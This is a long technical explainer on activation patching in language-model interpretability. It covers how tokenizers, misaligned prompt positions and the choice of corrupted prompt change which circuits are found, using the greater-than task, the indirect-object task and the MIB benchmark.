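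In a patching experiment, reporting the two steps separately is useful because a patch can change the combined score through either one, and the two may use different components. The first step mainly compares tens digits at the end of the prompt, and the second compares units digits one position later.

A model could also do well on either version by always answering 9 or 99, without comparing anything. Hanna and colleagues guard against this with a second measure, cutoff sharpness, which is the probability of the year just after YY minus the probability of the year just before YY. It averaged 6.0% for GPT-2 small. The equivalent for tens digits after 1732 would be P(4) − P(2).

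### Four ways to redesign the prompt

Llama 3 needs new prompts as well as a new metric. There are at least four options:

| Redesign | Example | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Force the old split | from the year 17 + 32 to the year 17 | last two digits |
| End the prompt inside the year | from the year 1732 to the year 173 | last digit |
| Predict a three-digit token | from the year 1732 to the year | first three digits |
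| Ask a yes/no question | Is 1745 later than 1732? | yes or no |

#### Forcing the old split

A researcher can bypass the tokenizer and feed the model the tokens 17 and 32 directly. This keeps the whole layout of the original experiment, including the single changed token, the "01" corruption and the probability difference, but it may not preserve the model's normal way of processing a year. The failure of Llama-3-8B is a reason for caution, since the prompts in that test forced the old split at the end by making the model continue from "17".

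Sah provides more detailed evidence, having built a calculator directly into the weights of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B without any training. When the text contains a calculation such as "5000 - 3755 =", the added circuit computes and writes the result. One version wrote results one digit per token, although Granite normally groups up to three digits in a token.

On 60 grade-school word problems, this version lowered Granite's accuracy from 68.33% to 36.67%. Nineteen problems went from right to wrong and none went the other way. In 18 of the 19, the calculator's results were correct, but Granite's reasoning went wrong afterwards. It copied 64 as 6.4, took only the 8 from 80, or followed a correct 1250 with "Wait, that's wrong".

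To test whether the changed weights were the cause, Sah gave the original Granite the same text for two of these problems and varied only the tokens of the last number. When 1245 was split into four single digits, the model continued with "1.2.4.5 / 15". When it was split into 1 and 245, the model correctly divided 1245 by 15 and got 83. This test covered only two problems, but the other results agree with it. Accuracy returned to 70% when the calculator wrote its results in Granite's normal groups, and single digits did no harm in Qwen 3.5 4B, whose tokenizer always produces them.

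Forced splits don't always hurt accuracy. Singh and Strouse used commas to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080. On additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Unusual separators such as "#" worked about as well, so familiarity with commas can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy often fell when the separators forced groups from the left. However, each prompt contained eight solved examples in the same format, which the greater-than prompts don't have.

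A forced split is therefore worth trying only if the target model still does the task well with it. Otherwise, a failure to find the circuit could mean either that the model lacks it or that the model can't process the input properly. Even a good result would show how the model handles an unusual input, which may differ from how it handles years in ordinary text.

#### Ending the prompt inside the year

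The prompt can instead stop at a boundary that the tokenizer uses. In Llama 3, "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 173" leaves one digit to predict, with 3 to 9 valid and 0 to 2 invalid. A suitable corrupted start year is 1730, which changes only the token 2 to 0. The original corrupted year, 1701, would change both tokens.

This version keeps the basic form of the GPT-2 computation. One token holds the changed value, some component has to move it to the end of the prompt, and the model has to raise the probability of every larger answer in a single step. But the prompt already includes the decade, so the model chooses among ten answers instead of GPT-2's hundred, and a mechanism that only compares single digits would be enough. The dataset has to exclude start years ending in 9, which leave no correct answer, and those ending in 0, which would be identical to their corrupted partners.

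#### Predicting a three-digit token

If the prompt stops before the end year, Llama 3 can answer with a token like "174". Hanna and colleagues tested a similar prompt on GPT-2 small by removing the final XX, and found that 89% of the model's total probability went to valid continuations. This is limited evidence because they counted any century token of XX or above as valid. After 1732, the token "17" counts as correct even though the model has not yet produced the last two digits.

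For Llama 3, predicting the next token requires a comparison, since 174 is valid and 172 is not. The token 173 is undecided, as the digit 3 was for digit-level models. The model still has to produce a larger year, so this redesign keeps more of the original output than a yes/no question. But the model must now supply the century too, so a patch may affect the components that copy "17" as well as those that compare the decades. Scoring only the tokens from 170 to 179 reduces this problem. The score becomes P(174 to 179) − P(170 to 172), which corresponds to the first-step score for digit-level models and makes the two kinds of model easier to compare.

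Three-digit quantities would avoid the token that leaves the comparison undecided. In a prompt about a price range that starts at $732, Llama 3 encodes the start value and the answer as one token each. But the source model's frequency-based tokenizer splits many three-digit numbers irregularly, so running the same task on that model would require a filtered set of numbers.

#### Asking a yes/no question

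A yes/no question works with any tokenizer that encodes each answer as a single token, and a 2026 comparison across model families used this format. The model still has to compare two numbers, but it no longer has to write one. In GPT-2, the last MLPs of the circuit raise the probabilities of all later years, which isn't necessary for answering "yes" or "no".

GPT-2 doesn't always use the same circuit when a task requires comparing numbers. Hanna and colleagues tested the prompt "17YY is smaller than 17", which the greater-than circuit could have solved. The model always predicted YY, and on this and other failed tasks it relied on a different set of heads and MLPs. Finding a different circuit for a yes/no question in Llama 3 would therefore be weak evidence of whether Llama 3 and GPT-2 complete a span of years differently.

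The obvious control is to ask GPT-2 the same question, but it may not be able to answer. Mueller and colleagues report that GPT-2 small got only 6% of the answers right on simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, even though the prompt stated the colour.

For a target model that splits numbers into single digits, the original prompt with the two-step metric stays closest to the GPT-2 experiment. For Llama 3, ending the prompt at 173 is better for tracing how one value travels to the output, while scoring the tokens from 170 to 179 is better for studying how the model compares decades.

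### The same problem in arithmetic

Arithmetic answers raise the same difficulty, even though the prompts don't end partway through a number. The MIB benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, includes addition and subtraction questions on numbers with up to two digits, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?". They generated about 75,000 questions from all pairs of such numbers, with six wordings for each pair. Gemma-2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B split the answer 38 into two tokens, while Llama-3.1 8B uses one token even for the largest possible sum, 198.

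MIB's exact-match rule counts an answer as correct only if all its tokens are right, so all these models can be scored on the same questions. On addition, Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.95, Gemma-2 2B 0.74 and Qwen2.5 0.5B 0.30. These scores measure different things, because Llama has to get one prediction right for each answer, while the other two models usually need two or three in a row. The scores don't isolate the effect of the tokenizer, though, because the models also differ greatly in size and training.

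The logit difference is harder to transfer. Suppose the clean prompt is 13 + 25 and the corrupted prompt is 14 + 25. In Llama, the answers 38 and 39 are different tokens, and patching can shift the model from one to the other. In a digit-level model, both answers begin with 3, so the logit difference at the end of the prompt is always zero. Changing the corrupted prompt to 43 + 25 would make the first digits differ, since the answer is 68. Alternatively, the experimenter can append the 3 to both original prompts and measure the logit difference between 8 and 9 at the next token.

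Choosing a corrupted question that changes the first digit doesn't make the two experiments equivalent, because the models may have worked out different amounts of the answer by that point. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested this on three-digit additions such as 147 + 255 = 402. They used Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which write one digit at a time, and Llama-3-8B, which writes the answer as one token. They trained linear probes at every layer to recover each digit of the result from the hidden state at the last prompt token.

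In Gemma and Mistral, the probes recovered the first digit with high accuracy, the middle digit less well and the last digit poorly. Accuracy on the last digit stayed below 0.24 in all layers, compared with about 0.1 for guessing. In Llama-3, the probes recovered all three digits well, as one would expect, because the model has to produce them together.

Baeumel and colleagues propose that the digit-level models look only one digit ahead. For 147 + 293, the middle digits add up to 13, so they carry into the hundreds whatever the last digits are. For 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the carry depends on the last digits. A model that looks only one digit ahead would have to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

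From this rule they predict an accuracy of 97.4% on the first digit, close to what they measured without a solved example in the prompt (97.12% for Gemma and 94.60% for Mistral). But the prediction treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, which would put the prediction nearer 95%. A separate test with 100 problems for each of five carry patterns is more convincing, because both models had trouble with the first digit specifically when the middle digits added up to 9.

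A patch at the end of the prompt can therefore affect the whole answer in Llama-3 but mainly the first digit in Gemma or Mistral. If the same patch has a smaller effect on the complete answer in Gemma, this may be because Gemma computes the rest later.

The greater-than task allows a similar test. A digit-level model can reasonably choose 3 as the tens digit of the end year when the start year is 1732, but not when it is 1739, because no year after 1739 begins with 173. To distinguish these cases, the model has to use the start year's units digit when choosing the end year's tens digit. If it gives 3 the same probability in both cases, it is probably comparing only the tens digits at that step, and a circuit found there would cover only half of what GPT-2 does in one step.

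## What can be done when prompts no longer line up token by token?

Even with suitable names and numbers, two prompts can differ in length. Suppose a corrupted prompt replaces all three names in an indirect object sentence, and the target model's tokenizer splits one of the new names, "Emilee", into two pieces:

| Position | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After | After |
| 2 | Mary | Emi |
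| 3 | and | lee |
| 4 | John | and |
| 5 | left | Nick |
| 6 | , | left |
| 7 | John | , |
| 8 | gave | Sarah |
| 9 | a | gave |
| 10 | drink | a |
| 11 | to | drink |
| 12 | | to |

Position 7 is S2 in the clean prompt and a comma in the corrupted one. Code that copies position 7 into position 7 writes the activation for "John" onto the comma and leaves the activation for "Sarah", which should have been replaced, unchanged. The heads that normally attend to S2 may not attend to the comma, which makes S2 seem unimportant. Or the copied activation may contain the features those heads attend to, in which case the patch partly works despite being at the wrong position.

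The error is easier to spot at END. After the last layer, the logits depend only on the residual stream at END, so copying it from the clean run must give a score of exactly 1. Here the clean END activation is copied onto "drink", so the score is 0. Counting positions from the end of the prompt would line up everything from "and" onwards, but only because the extra token comes early. If the split name were at S2, counting from the end would misplace IO and S1.

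Prompts can also be misaligned across examples even when the two prompts in each pair line up. If both prompts in a pair mention Calgary, which Llama-2 splits into three tokens, they still line up with each other. But S2 and END come two tokens later than in a pair with a one-token place name, so averaging by position number mixes different parts of the sentence. Checking only people's names won't reveal this problem.

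### Shifts that are hard to see in the text

Many models are trained with a special start-of-text token before the prompt. The TransformerLens library adds one by default, even for models trained without it, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. According to notes in the library's source code, TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), this token causes most off-by-one position errors. Positions hard-coded from a run without the token will all be one too low when it is present, and tokenizing a name by itself to measure its length will give one token too many.

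Whether a tokenizer adds a start-of-text token by default can change within a model family. On Hugging Face, dzhulgakov reported in *Tokenizer BOS behavior is inconsistent with Llama 3.1* that the Llama 3.1 tokenizer turned "hello" into two tokens, starting with the start-of-text token, while an early Llama 3.2 tokenizer returned only one. Some tokenizers, including Llama's, also split the text itself differently depending on whether the start-of-text token is added automatically or manually, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module*.

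A missing start-of-text token may change attention patterns as well as position numbers. If the heads attend to the first position by default, they will attend to the first word instead, which in some templates is a name.

Spaces cause similar trouble. In an example from hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas*, a Llama-style tokenizer turns " ipsum" into one token but " 123" into four (a lone space and three digits). Two ways of assembling the same chat prompt differed by such spaces, which are easy to miss in the decoded text. Joining fragments can also change the tokens where they meet, so token positions need to be computed from the finished prompt.

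When researchers run several prompts at once, the software pads the shorter ones with extra tokens. Padding on the right keeps each word at its original position number but leaves END at different positions in prompts of different lengths. Padding on the left lines up END but shifts everything before it. Later tokens can also attend to this left padding, so the software has to mask it and correct the position numbers. TransformerLens computes such a mask when the tokenizer pads on the left.

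### Dropping pairs or using a single template

The simplest remedy is to drop every pair whose prompts differ in token count. *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, does this in its patching experiments on pretrained models. These experiments cover only replaced and misspelled words. Deleting words changes the token count, so the patching results don't show how models recover from it, even though it was one of the two kinds of corruption that reduced accuracy most.

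The filter also affects which examples remain. Replacements in this study are common function words such as "the", so replacing a three-token word usually shortens the prompt, and the filter removes the pair. In most surviving pairs, every replaced word was a single token, which favours common words. Misspelling a common word tends to break it into more tokens, so the filter probably favours lightly misspelled prompts too. In the study's main patching result, the effect moves from corrupted to uncorrupted positions in later layers. The same shift appears in small models for which the researchers built a tokenizer with one token per number, so the result doesn't depend on the filtered pairs alone.

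Filtering discards more data when several prompts have to match at once. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models process drug names, replaces all or part of each real name with an invented one and compares four versions of each prompt. All four must have the same number of tokens, both in the drug name and in the whole prompt. After a further filter for prompts with a measurable effect, 168 sets remained.

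Prompts line up token by token if they all come from one template with fixed-length words, as in the greater-than dataset. Haklay and colleagues call this full alignment. However, the results then apply to only one sentence form. In the indirect object task, a single template also fixes the distance between S1 and S2, so you can't tell from the data whether a head responds to that distance or to an absolute position.

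Some experiments can't use either remedy because the model writes part of the prompt. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) studies distilled DeepSeek R1 models, which write out their reasoning before answering. One pair of prompts asks whether a shape has 5 or 6 sides, with a pentagon in one prompt and a hexagon in the other, and the two reasoning texts differ in length. The researchers padded each segment to equal length and inserted a short, fixed-format phrase at the same position in both prompts. Within that phrase, patching the token that determines the answer raised the normalised logit difference by up to about 0.5.

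The researchers patched only the inserted phrase and the last few answer tokens, because most of the remaining reasoning tokens had no counterpart in the other prompt. The experiment therefore shows that the model can use information at the inserted phrase, but it does not show where that information would be in reasoning the model wrote freely.

### Patching by role

Prompts of different lengths may still have the same few important token roles. Wang and colleagues' indirect object prompts come from 15 templates, but all contain IO, S1, S1+1 (the token after S1), S2 and END. Code can look up these five positions in each prompt and patch by role. Haklay and colleagues call this partial alignment and note that the five roles are enough to build a faithful circuit.

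TransformerLens has a function that finds the first or last occurrence of a token, so searching for the repeated name gives S1 or S2. It raises an error if the name isn't a single token, which is safer than returning a wrong position.

However, the five roles come from work on GPT-2 small. Another model might gather information about the two people at the comma before the second clause, and an experiment that patches only the five roles would miss that step.

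If names can have several tokens, each role also needs a rule for which piece to patch. Earlier evidence on how models combine word pieces pointed to the last one, and the drug-name study supports this. In a medical model, Meditron3, it measured the largest patching effect at any layer for each part of the prompt:

| Patched token | Layer of largest effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the drug name | 1 | 0.0035 |
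| Second-to-last token of the name | 3 | 0.0858 |
| Last token of the name | 4 | 0.1764 |
| First token after the name | 14 | 0.0105 |
| Last token of the prompt | 25 | 0.2734 |

The last piece has about twice the effect of the one before it, so patching only the last piece misses a substantial effect. Drug names are also a special case because their endings, such as "-olol" for beta blockers, often mark the type of drug. The last piece may have the largest effect because it contains that ending, not because the model has combined the whole name there. First names have no such regular endings, so the rule needs testing again before use in the indirect object task.

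### Patching whole spans

A researcher who doesn't know which token of a name matters can patch all of them together. This is straightforward if the names in the two prompts have the same number of tokens. If "Mary" has one and "Emilee" has two, the researcher has to decide which activation goes where.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* solves this with anchors. Its prompts have fixed section markers, such as SITUATION and TASK, and the algorithm also locates the option labels, reward amounts and time values. It matches these points in the two prompts and spaces the positions between them proportionally. If two neighbouring anchors are at a and b in one prompt and at c and d in the other, position p maps to

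c + (p − a) × (d − c) / (b − a)

Suppose a section runs from position 20 to 26 in one prompt and from 20 to 23 in the other. Position 22 then maps to 21, and position 24 to 22. Position 23 maps to 21.5, which must be rounded to 21 or 22, so two activations are assigned to the same position. The method keeps each activation in the right section, but within a section it matches tokens by relative position, not meaning.

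Patching a longer span also reveals less about where the information is. In the extreme case, copying the residual stream at every position after some layer always restores the clean output, because the later layers take no other input. The study therefore patches the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice.

### Summing over positions

Automatic methods for finding circuits often avoid position labels altogether. They score the edges of the computation graph, where an edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches another's input. Testing each edge with its own patch would take too long. For the indirect object task, Haklay and colleagues count an average of about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 26 million in Llama-3-8B when each position has its own copies. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs:

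edge score ≈ (corrupted output − clean output) · gradient

An edge's score is the change in the sending component's output multiplied by the gradient, which measures how strongly the task metric responds to a small change in the receiving component's input. Many methods then sum each edge's scores over all positions, so a prompt of any length gives one number per edge. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* similarly averages its patching scores across templates and token lengths.

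Haklay and colleagues illustrate two ways in which the sum can give a wrong ranking, with three edges at two positions:

| Problem | Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Cancellation | B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cancellation | C | −10 | 12 | 2 |
| Overestimation | A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Overestimation | B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Overestimation | C | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

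In both cases, edge A has the largest effect at any single position but ranks last. In the first case, A's two large effects have opposite signs and cancel. In the second, edges with moderate effects at both positions rank above A, which matters at only one. Using absolute values prevents the cancellation but not the overestimation.

To find out how often scores cancel across positions, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task in two ways. One ranking summed absolute scores over positions, while the other summed signed scores and then took absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. Rankings also vary with the choice of examples, so as a control they applied the same aggregation to three different subsets of the data, where the difference was only 3.9%.

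The test for overestimation compared the sum of absolute scores with each edge's largest absolute score at any position. The results were similar to those of the other test, with a difference of 17.5% against 3.6% in the control. Among the top 10% of edges, the difference in both tests was still about 12%, against just over 2% in the control.

About five sixths of the top edges are therefore the same either way, but the rest depend on how the researcher aggregates. Two teams that treat position differently could report noticeably different circuits for the same model and data. These percentages don't show which ranking is better, but faithfulness tests provide some evidence. On the greater-than task, circuits that distinguish positions were as faithful as circuits that ignore them, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores position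 has to include each chosen edge at every position.

The size of the problem probably depends on the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which uses prompts with a repeated sequence, first scored edges without regard to position and then rescored them at each of five positions. In five models, 64–74% of the total score was at END, the position where the model makes its prediction. A sum over positions on this task therefore mostly reflects END, but the scores from other positions, about a third of the total, could still cancel or accumulate.

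### Schemas

Haklay and colleagues propose keeping position information when prompts vary in length by using a schema that divides every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans, each made of one or more neighbouring tokens. The table shows their hand-made schema for indirect object prompts in which IO comes first. The last column shows it applied to an invented prompt in which a name and a place are each split into multiple tokens.

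| Span | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "When Emilee and John went to Calgary, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | When | When |
| IO | Mary | Emi + lee |
| and | and | and |
| S1 | John | John |
| S1+1 | went | went |
| action1 | to + the + store + , | to + Cal + g + ary + , |
| S2 | John | John |
| action2 | gave + a + drink | gave + a + drink |
| to | to | to |

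The prompts have 14 and 16 tokens, but both have nine spans. The method treats each span as a single position and builds an abstract graph, with the same components and edges as the model's real computation graph for a nine-token prompt. It then finds a circuit in four steps:

1. Score the edges in each prompt's real graph, including those that connect different positions. For an attention head, this means estimating the effect of changing its query, key or value at one position.
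2. Assign each real edge to the abstract edge between the same components and the corresponding spans.
3. Add up the real scores for each abstract edge within a prompt, then average these sums over all prompts.
4. Build the circuit in the abstract graph, starting from the output and repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score that connects to the circuit so far.

In symbols, with D prompts in the dataset, the score of an abstract edge e is

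score(e) = (1 / D) × Σ over prompts × Σ over real edges assigned to e

Suppose a head at END reads from the IO span. In the prompt with "Mary", there is one real edge, with a score of 0.6. In the prompt with "Emilee", the edges from "Emi" and "lee" score 0.1 and 0.7, which add up to 0.8. The abstract edge's score is the average over the two prompts, 0.7.

To test the circuit, the method maps it back to each prompt, removes every edge outside it, and compares the output with the full model's. If the abstract edge is in the circuit, the first prompt keeps its one real edge and the second keeps both. The same abstract circuit can therefore have different numbers of real edges in different prompts, so Haklay and colleagues report the average size.

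They also automated the design of schemas. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposed three schemas from small groups of examples, merged them and assigned each prompt's tokens to spans. In one version, it also received a mask marking the tokens that most affected the target model's output, according to a gradient-based score. Software checked that the spans were in the right order and that every token belonged to exactly one.

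On the greater-than task, the schema made without the mask put the whole start year into one span, and small circuits were less faithful. Adding the mask led the schema to separate the century from the last two digits, as the human-designed schema did.

The automatic process gave different results between runs. In three runs on the indirect object task for GPT-2 small without the mask, 48.1%, 92.4% and 88.8% of prompts had valid spans. Someone repeating such an experiment would therefore need the schema and the token assignments, as well as the instructions that produced them.

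For Llama-3-8B, the automatically generated schemas produced slightly more faithful circuits than the human-designed one, which extends the roles from GPT-2 small. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the older schema may not suit the larger model, and they recommend designing a schema for each combination of task and model. The evidence for this is thin, because the results in their appendix, which cover three runs and both name orders, show no significant difference between the schemas for this model. It is clearer that all the schemas did better than ignoring position.

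### What schemas leave unsolved

A schema requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt. Half of the indirect object templates put IO before S1 and half put S1 first, so Haklay and colleagues had to split the dataset in two and find a separate circuit for each half. A single schema could cover both halves only by merging IO and S1 into one span, which would mix the signals from the two names the model must tell apart to do the task.

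Schemas also don't align a clean prompt with its corrupted partner. Each edge score still depends on the difference between the two prompts' activations at the same position. The first pair in this section has "Mary" at position 2 in one prompt and "Emi" and "lee" at positions 2 and 3 in the other, so its scores would be wrong before they were summed. Correct scores require names with the same number of tokens, a mapping between the positions, or a baseline that doesn't come from a single partner prompt.

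Scores are still summed within a span. If "Emi" and "lee" have opposite effects, they cancel, and a long span such as "action1" can accumulate many small effects. The abstract edge also doesn't show which token carries the fact. In the example above, "lee" provides most of the score, but the circuit also keeps the edge from "Emi". To separate their effects, a researcher has to patch the tokens one at a time, using names that split into the same number of tokens.

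## How does the choice of corrupted prompt change what patching finds?

If a component has the same activation on both prompts, copying that activation from one run into the other changes nothing, however important the component is. Patching can therefore reveal only components that respond to the difference between the prompts, so choosing a different corrupted prompt changes which components it can find.

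Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation locates components that track the language, but it may miss those that recall the fact, since both prompts depend on the same fact. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates components that select which fact to recall.

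The position of the change matters too. In GPT-2 and similar models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so all activations before the first changed token are identical in both runs. The previous token heads of the indirect object circuit act at the token after S1. If only S2 changes, their activations there are identical in both runs, so patching them there has no effect in any such model.

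### Five corruptions of one sentence

The table shows five ways to corrupt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The last column is a prediction based on the roles Wang and colleagues found for the heads in GPT-2 small.

| Corruption | Names in order | What changes | Heads that should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mary, John, John | | |
| Swap S2 with IO | Mary, John, Mary | Which name repeats, and where it first appears | Duplicate token, induction, S-inhibition, name mover |
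| Put a third name at S2 | Mary, John, Alice | Whether any name repeats | Duplicate token, induction, S-inhibition, name mover |
| Replace all names, keep the repetition | Alice, Bob, Bob | Name identity | Name mover, previous token, S-inhibition (token signal only) |
| Replace all names, remove the repetition | Alice, Bob, Carol | Name identity, and whether any name repeats | All of them |
| Swap the first two names | John, Mary, John | Order | Duplicate token, induction, S-inhibition (position signal only) |

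Wang and colleagues tested part of this by patching the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from altered sentences into the original. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did when the repeated name came from the other position, but by less than 8% as much when the name was different and the position was the same. The duplicate token and induction heads mostly carry position, so a corruption that replaces the names but keeps the pattern would make them look unimportant.

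Swapping the first two names is unusual because the right answer is still "Mary". The clean and corrupted logit differences are then almost equal, so the normalised patching score divides by a number close to zero, and researchers have to report the raw change instead. The pair is still informative because the model gets both prompts right but picks the wrong name when the position signal comes from one and the names from the other. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with this swap, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99.

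Descriptions of corruptions aren't always reliable. Heimersheim and Nanda have a similar table, with "John and Mary … John" as the clean prompt. One row describes changing the names' positions while keeping the subject and indirect object the same, but its example, "Mary and John … Mary", changes the subject from John to Mary. The example does fit the row's stated purpose, which is to trace the indirect object's name while its position stays fixed. Anyone rebuilding a dataset should copy the example prompts rather than rely on the descriptions.

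### Corrupting S2, or S1 and IO

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of corrupted prompt matters in GPT-2 small. They patched each attention head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run and averaged the effects over 500 indirect object prompts. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

One experiment compared two ways of corrupting S2. Token replacement puts IO in place of S2, which gives another ordinary sentence. Gaussian noise leaves the text unchanged and adds random numbers to the embedding of S2, scaled to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. A second experiment left S2 unchanged and corrupted S1 and IO, either with noise or by replacing them with two random names.

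They also measured the output by the logit difference, the probability of the right name, and the KL divergence, which compares all the model's next-token probabilities with those from the clean run. The table lists the heads that helped with the task. "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Method | Measure | S2 corrupted | S1 and IO corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
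| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |

With S2 corrupted, patching missed at least two of the three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) in every setting. With S1 and IO corrupted, it found all three in five of the six settings, but found none of the S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) in any setting.

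With token replacement and the logit difference, the two experiments identified seven helpful heads in total, but only one, 9.9, appeared in both lists, even though the model, measure and threshold were the same. If two teams had obtained these lists from different models, they could easily have concluded that the circuit did not replicate.

Zhang and Nanda suggest that replacing S2 with IO traces the value or position of the indirect object, while changing the names at S1 and IO highlights where the model processes those names. This explanation fits the second result but doesn't fully explain the first. When IO replaces S2, the name movers switch from copying "Mary" to copying "John", so their outputs change and they should respond. The S-inhibition heads should also respond when S1 and IO change, because S2 then no longer repeats an earlier name.

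The direction of patching probably explains both gaps. In the corrupted prompt "Mary, John, Mary", restoring one S-inhibition head redirects several name movers towards "Mary" at once, while restoring one name mover restores only that head's own contribution. The S-inhibition heads therefore have larger effects. Because the threshold depends on the spread of effects, these larger effects can raise it enough to exclude a name mover.

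The corrupted prompt "Alice, Bob, John" doesn't contain "Mary". Restoring an S-inhibition head can direct the name movers to the right position, but they will copy "Alice" from it. Only restoring a head that already carries "Mary" can restore the answer. The same thing happens in the earlier toy circuit, where restoring A alone does nothing because C needs both A and B.

Patching from the corrupted run into the clean one should therefore reveal the S-inhibition heads again. Wang and colleagues patched in that direction, using sentences with three new names, and found both groups. But their evidence is indirect, because they used path patching and also replaced S2.

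### Does noise break the model?

For the indirect object task, which tokens were corrupted mattered more than whether they were corrupted with noise or replacement. When S2 was corrupted and the logit difference was the measure, patching with noise found the same five heads as patching with replacement, plus a duplicate token head. Zhang and Nanda still recommend replacement, because noise gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training.

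They support this with measurements of the name movers' attention. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on IO. When IO replaced S2, the heads attended to S1 in the same way. With noise, they divided their attention between IO (0.26) and S1 (0.21). Restoring what the S-inhibition heads copy brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 after replacement but only to 0.49 after noise.

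The divided attention is weak evidence that noise breaks the mechanism. If S2 is unreadable, no name repeats, so nothing directs the name movers to one name over the other. An ordinary third name at S2 should have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues saw attention shift from IO to S1 when they patched the S-inhibition heads from sentences with three different names. The incomplete recovery to 0.49 is stronger evidence, but the best control would be to repeat the recovery test with a third name at S2.

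Noise also made head 0.10, which normally helps detect the repeated name, appear to hurt performance when Zhang and Nanda measured probability or KL divergence. The head reads the noisy embedding almost directly, and its usual attention to S1 largely disappeared.

The difference between the two methods varies by task:

- On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a peak in the early-middle MLPs that was two to five times as high as with replacement. The data were 145 pairs of prompts, matched for length under GPT-2's tokenizer.
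- On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement gave the sharper concentration, by up to a factor of four.
- On greater-than, noise produced a much less clear picture than the "01" corruption. Zhang and Nanda describe the two sets of heads as mostly disjoint, but their own results show more overlap than that. With the logit difference, three of the five helpful heads found by replacement also appear with noise.

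The choice of corruption also affects which heads a measure can detect. GPT-2 small has two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of the name they attend to. After IO replaced S2, the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The threshold for a negative effect was −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected, although it was detected using the logit difference. The problem gets worse when the corruption removes the right answer more completely. With three unrelated names, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and neither negative head was detected using probability.

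### MIB's eight counterfactuals

Mueller and colleagues argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, for instance, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name. For this reason, MIB provides the same counterfactuals to everyone.

For the indirect object task, seven of the eight corrupted prompts come from combining three changes: new random names, a swap of IO and S1, and a swap that puts IO at S2. The eighth, called ABC, puts a third name at S2. In MIB's example, Nick and John have been at a car dealership, and the model should complete "Nick offered a nail to" with "John".

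The last column of the table gives the logit difference that Wang and colleagues measured after patching the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small from sentences with the same combination of changes.

| Counterfactual | Names in order | Position of repeated name | Repeated name | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nick, John, Nick | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Swap IO and S1 | John, Nick, Nick | Changed | Original | −0.99 |
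| Swap IO and S2 | Nick, John, John | Changed | The other name | −3.16 |
| Both swaps | John, Nick, John | Original | The other name | 1.77 |
| Random names | Max, Fred, Max | Original | Random | 2.45 |
| Random names, swap IO and S1 | Fred, Max, Max | Changed | Random | −1.96 |
| Random names, swap IO and S2 | Max, Fred, Fred | Changed | Random | −1.96 |
| Random names, both swaps | Fred, Max, Fred | Original | Random | 2.45 |
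| ABC | Nick, John, Bob | None | None | Not measured |

The same set of heads can appear to have a small effect or to reverse the answer completely, depending on the counterfactual. The eight counterfactuals contain six distinct combinations, because when the names are random, it doesn't matter which one repeats.

MIB's track on locating variables uses the three counterfactuals that swap the original names. These can separate the position signal from the token signal because each one inverts a different combination of the two. The circuit track uses only ABC, which removes both signals, so a circuit from that track can show that a component matters but not whether it carries a name or a position.

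ABC also has no right answer. MIB generally defines the logit difference using the right answers to the two prompts, so for ABC the wrong name has to come from somewhere else. Anyone reproducing the result should check whether the code uses the original subject or the third name.

### Two meanings of "ABC"

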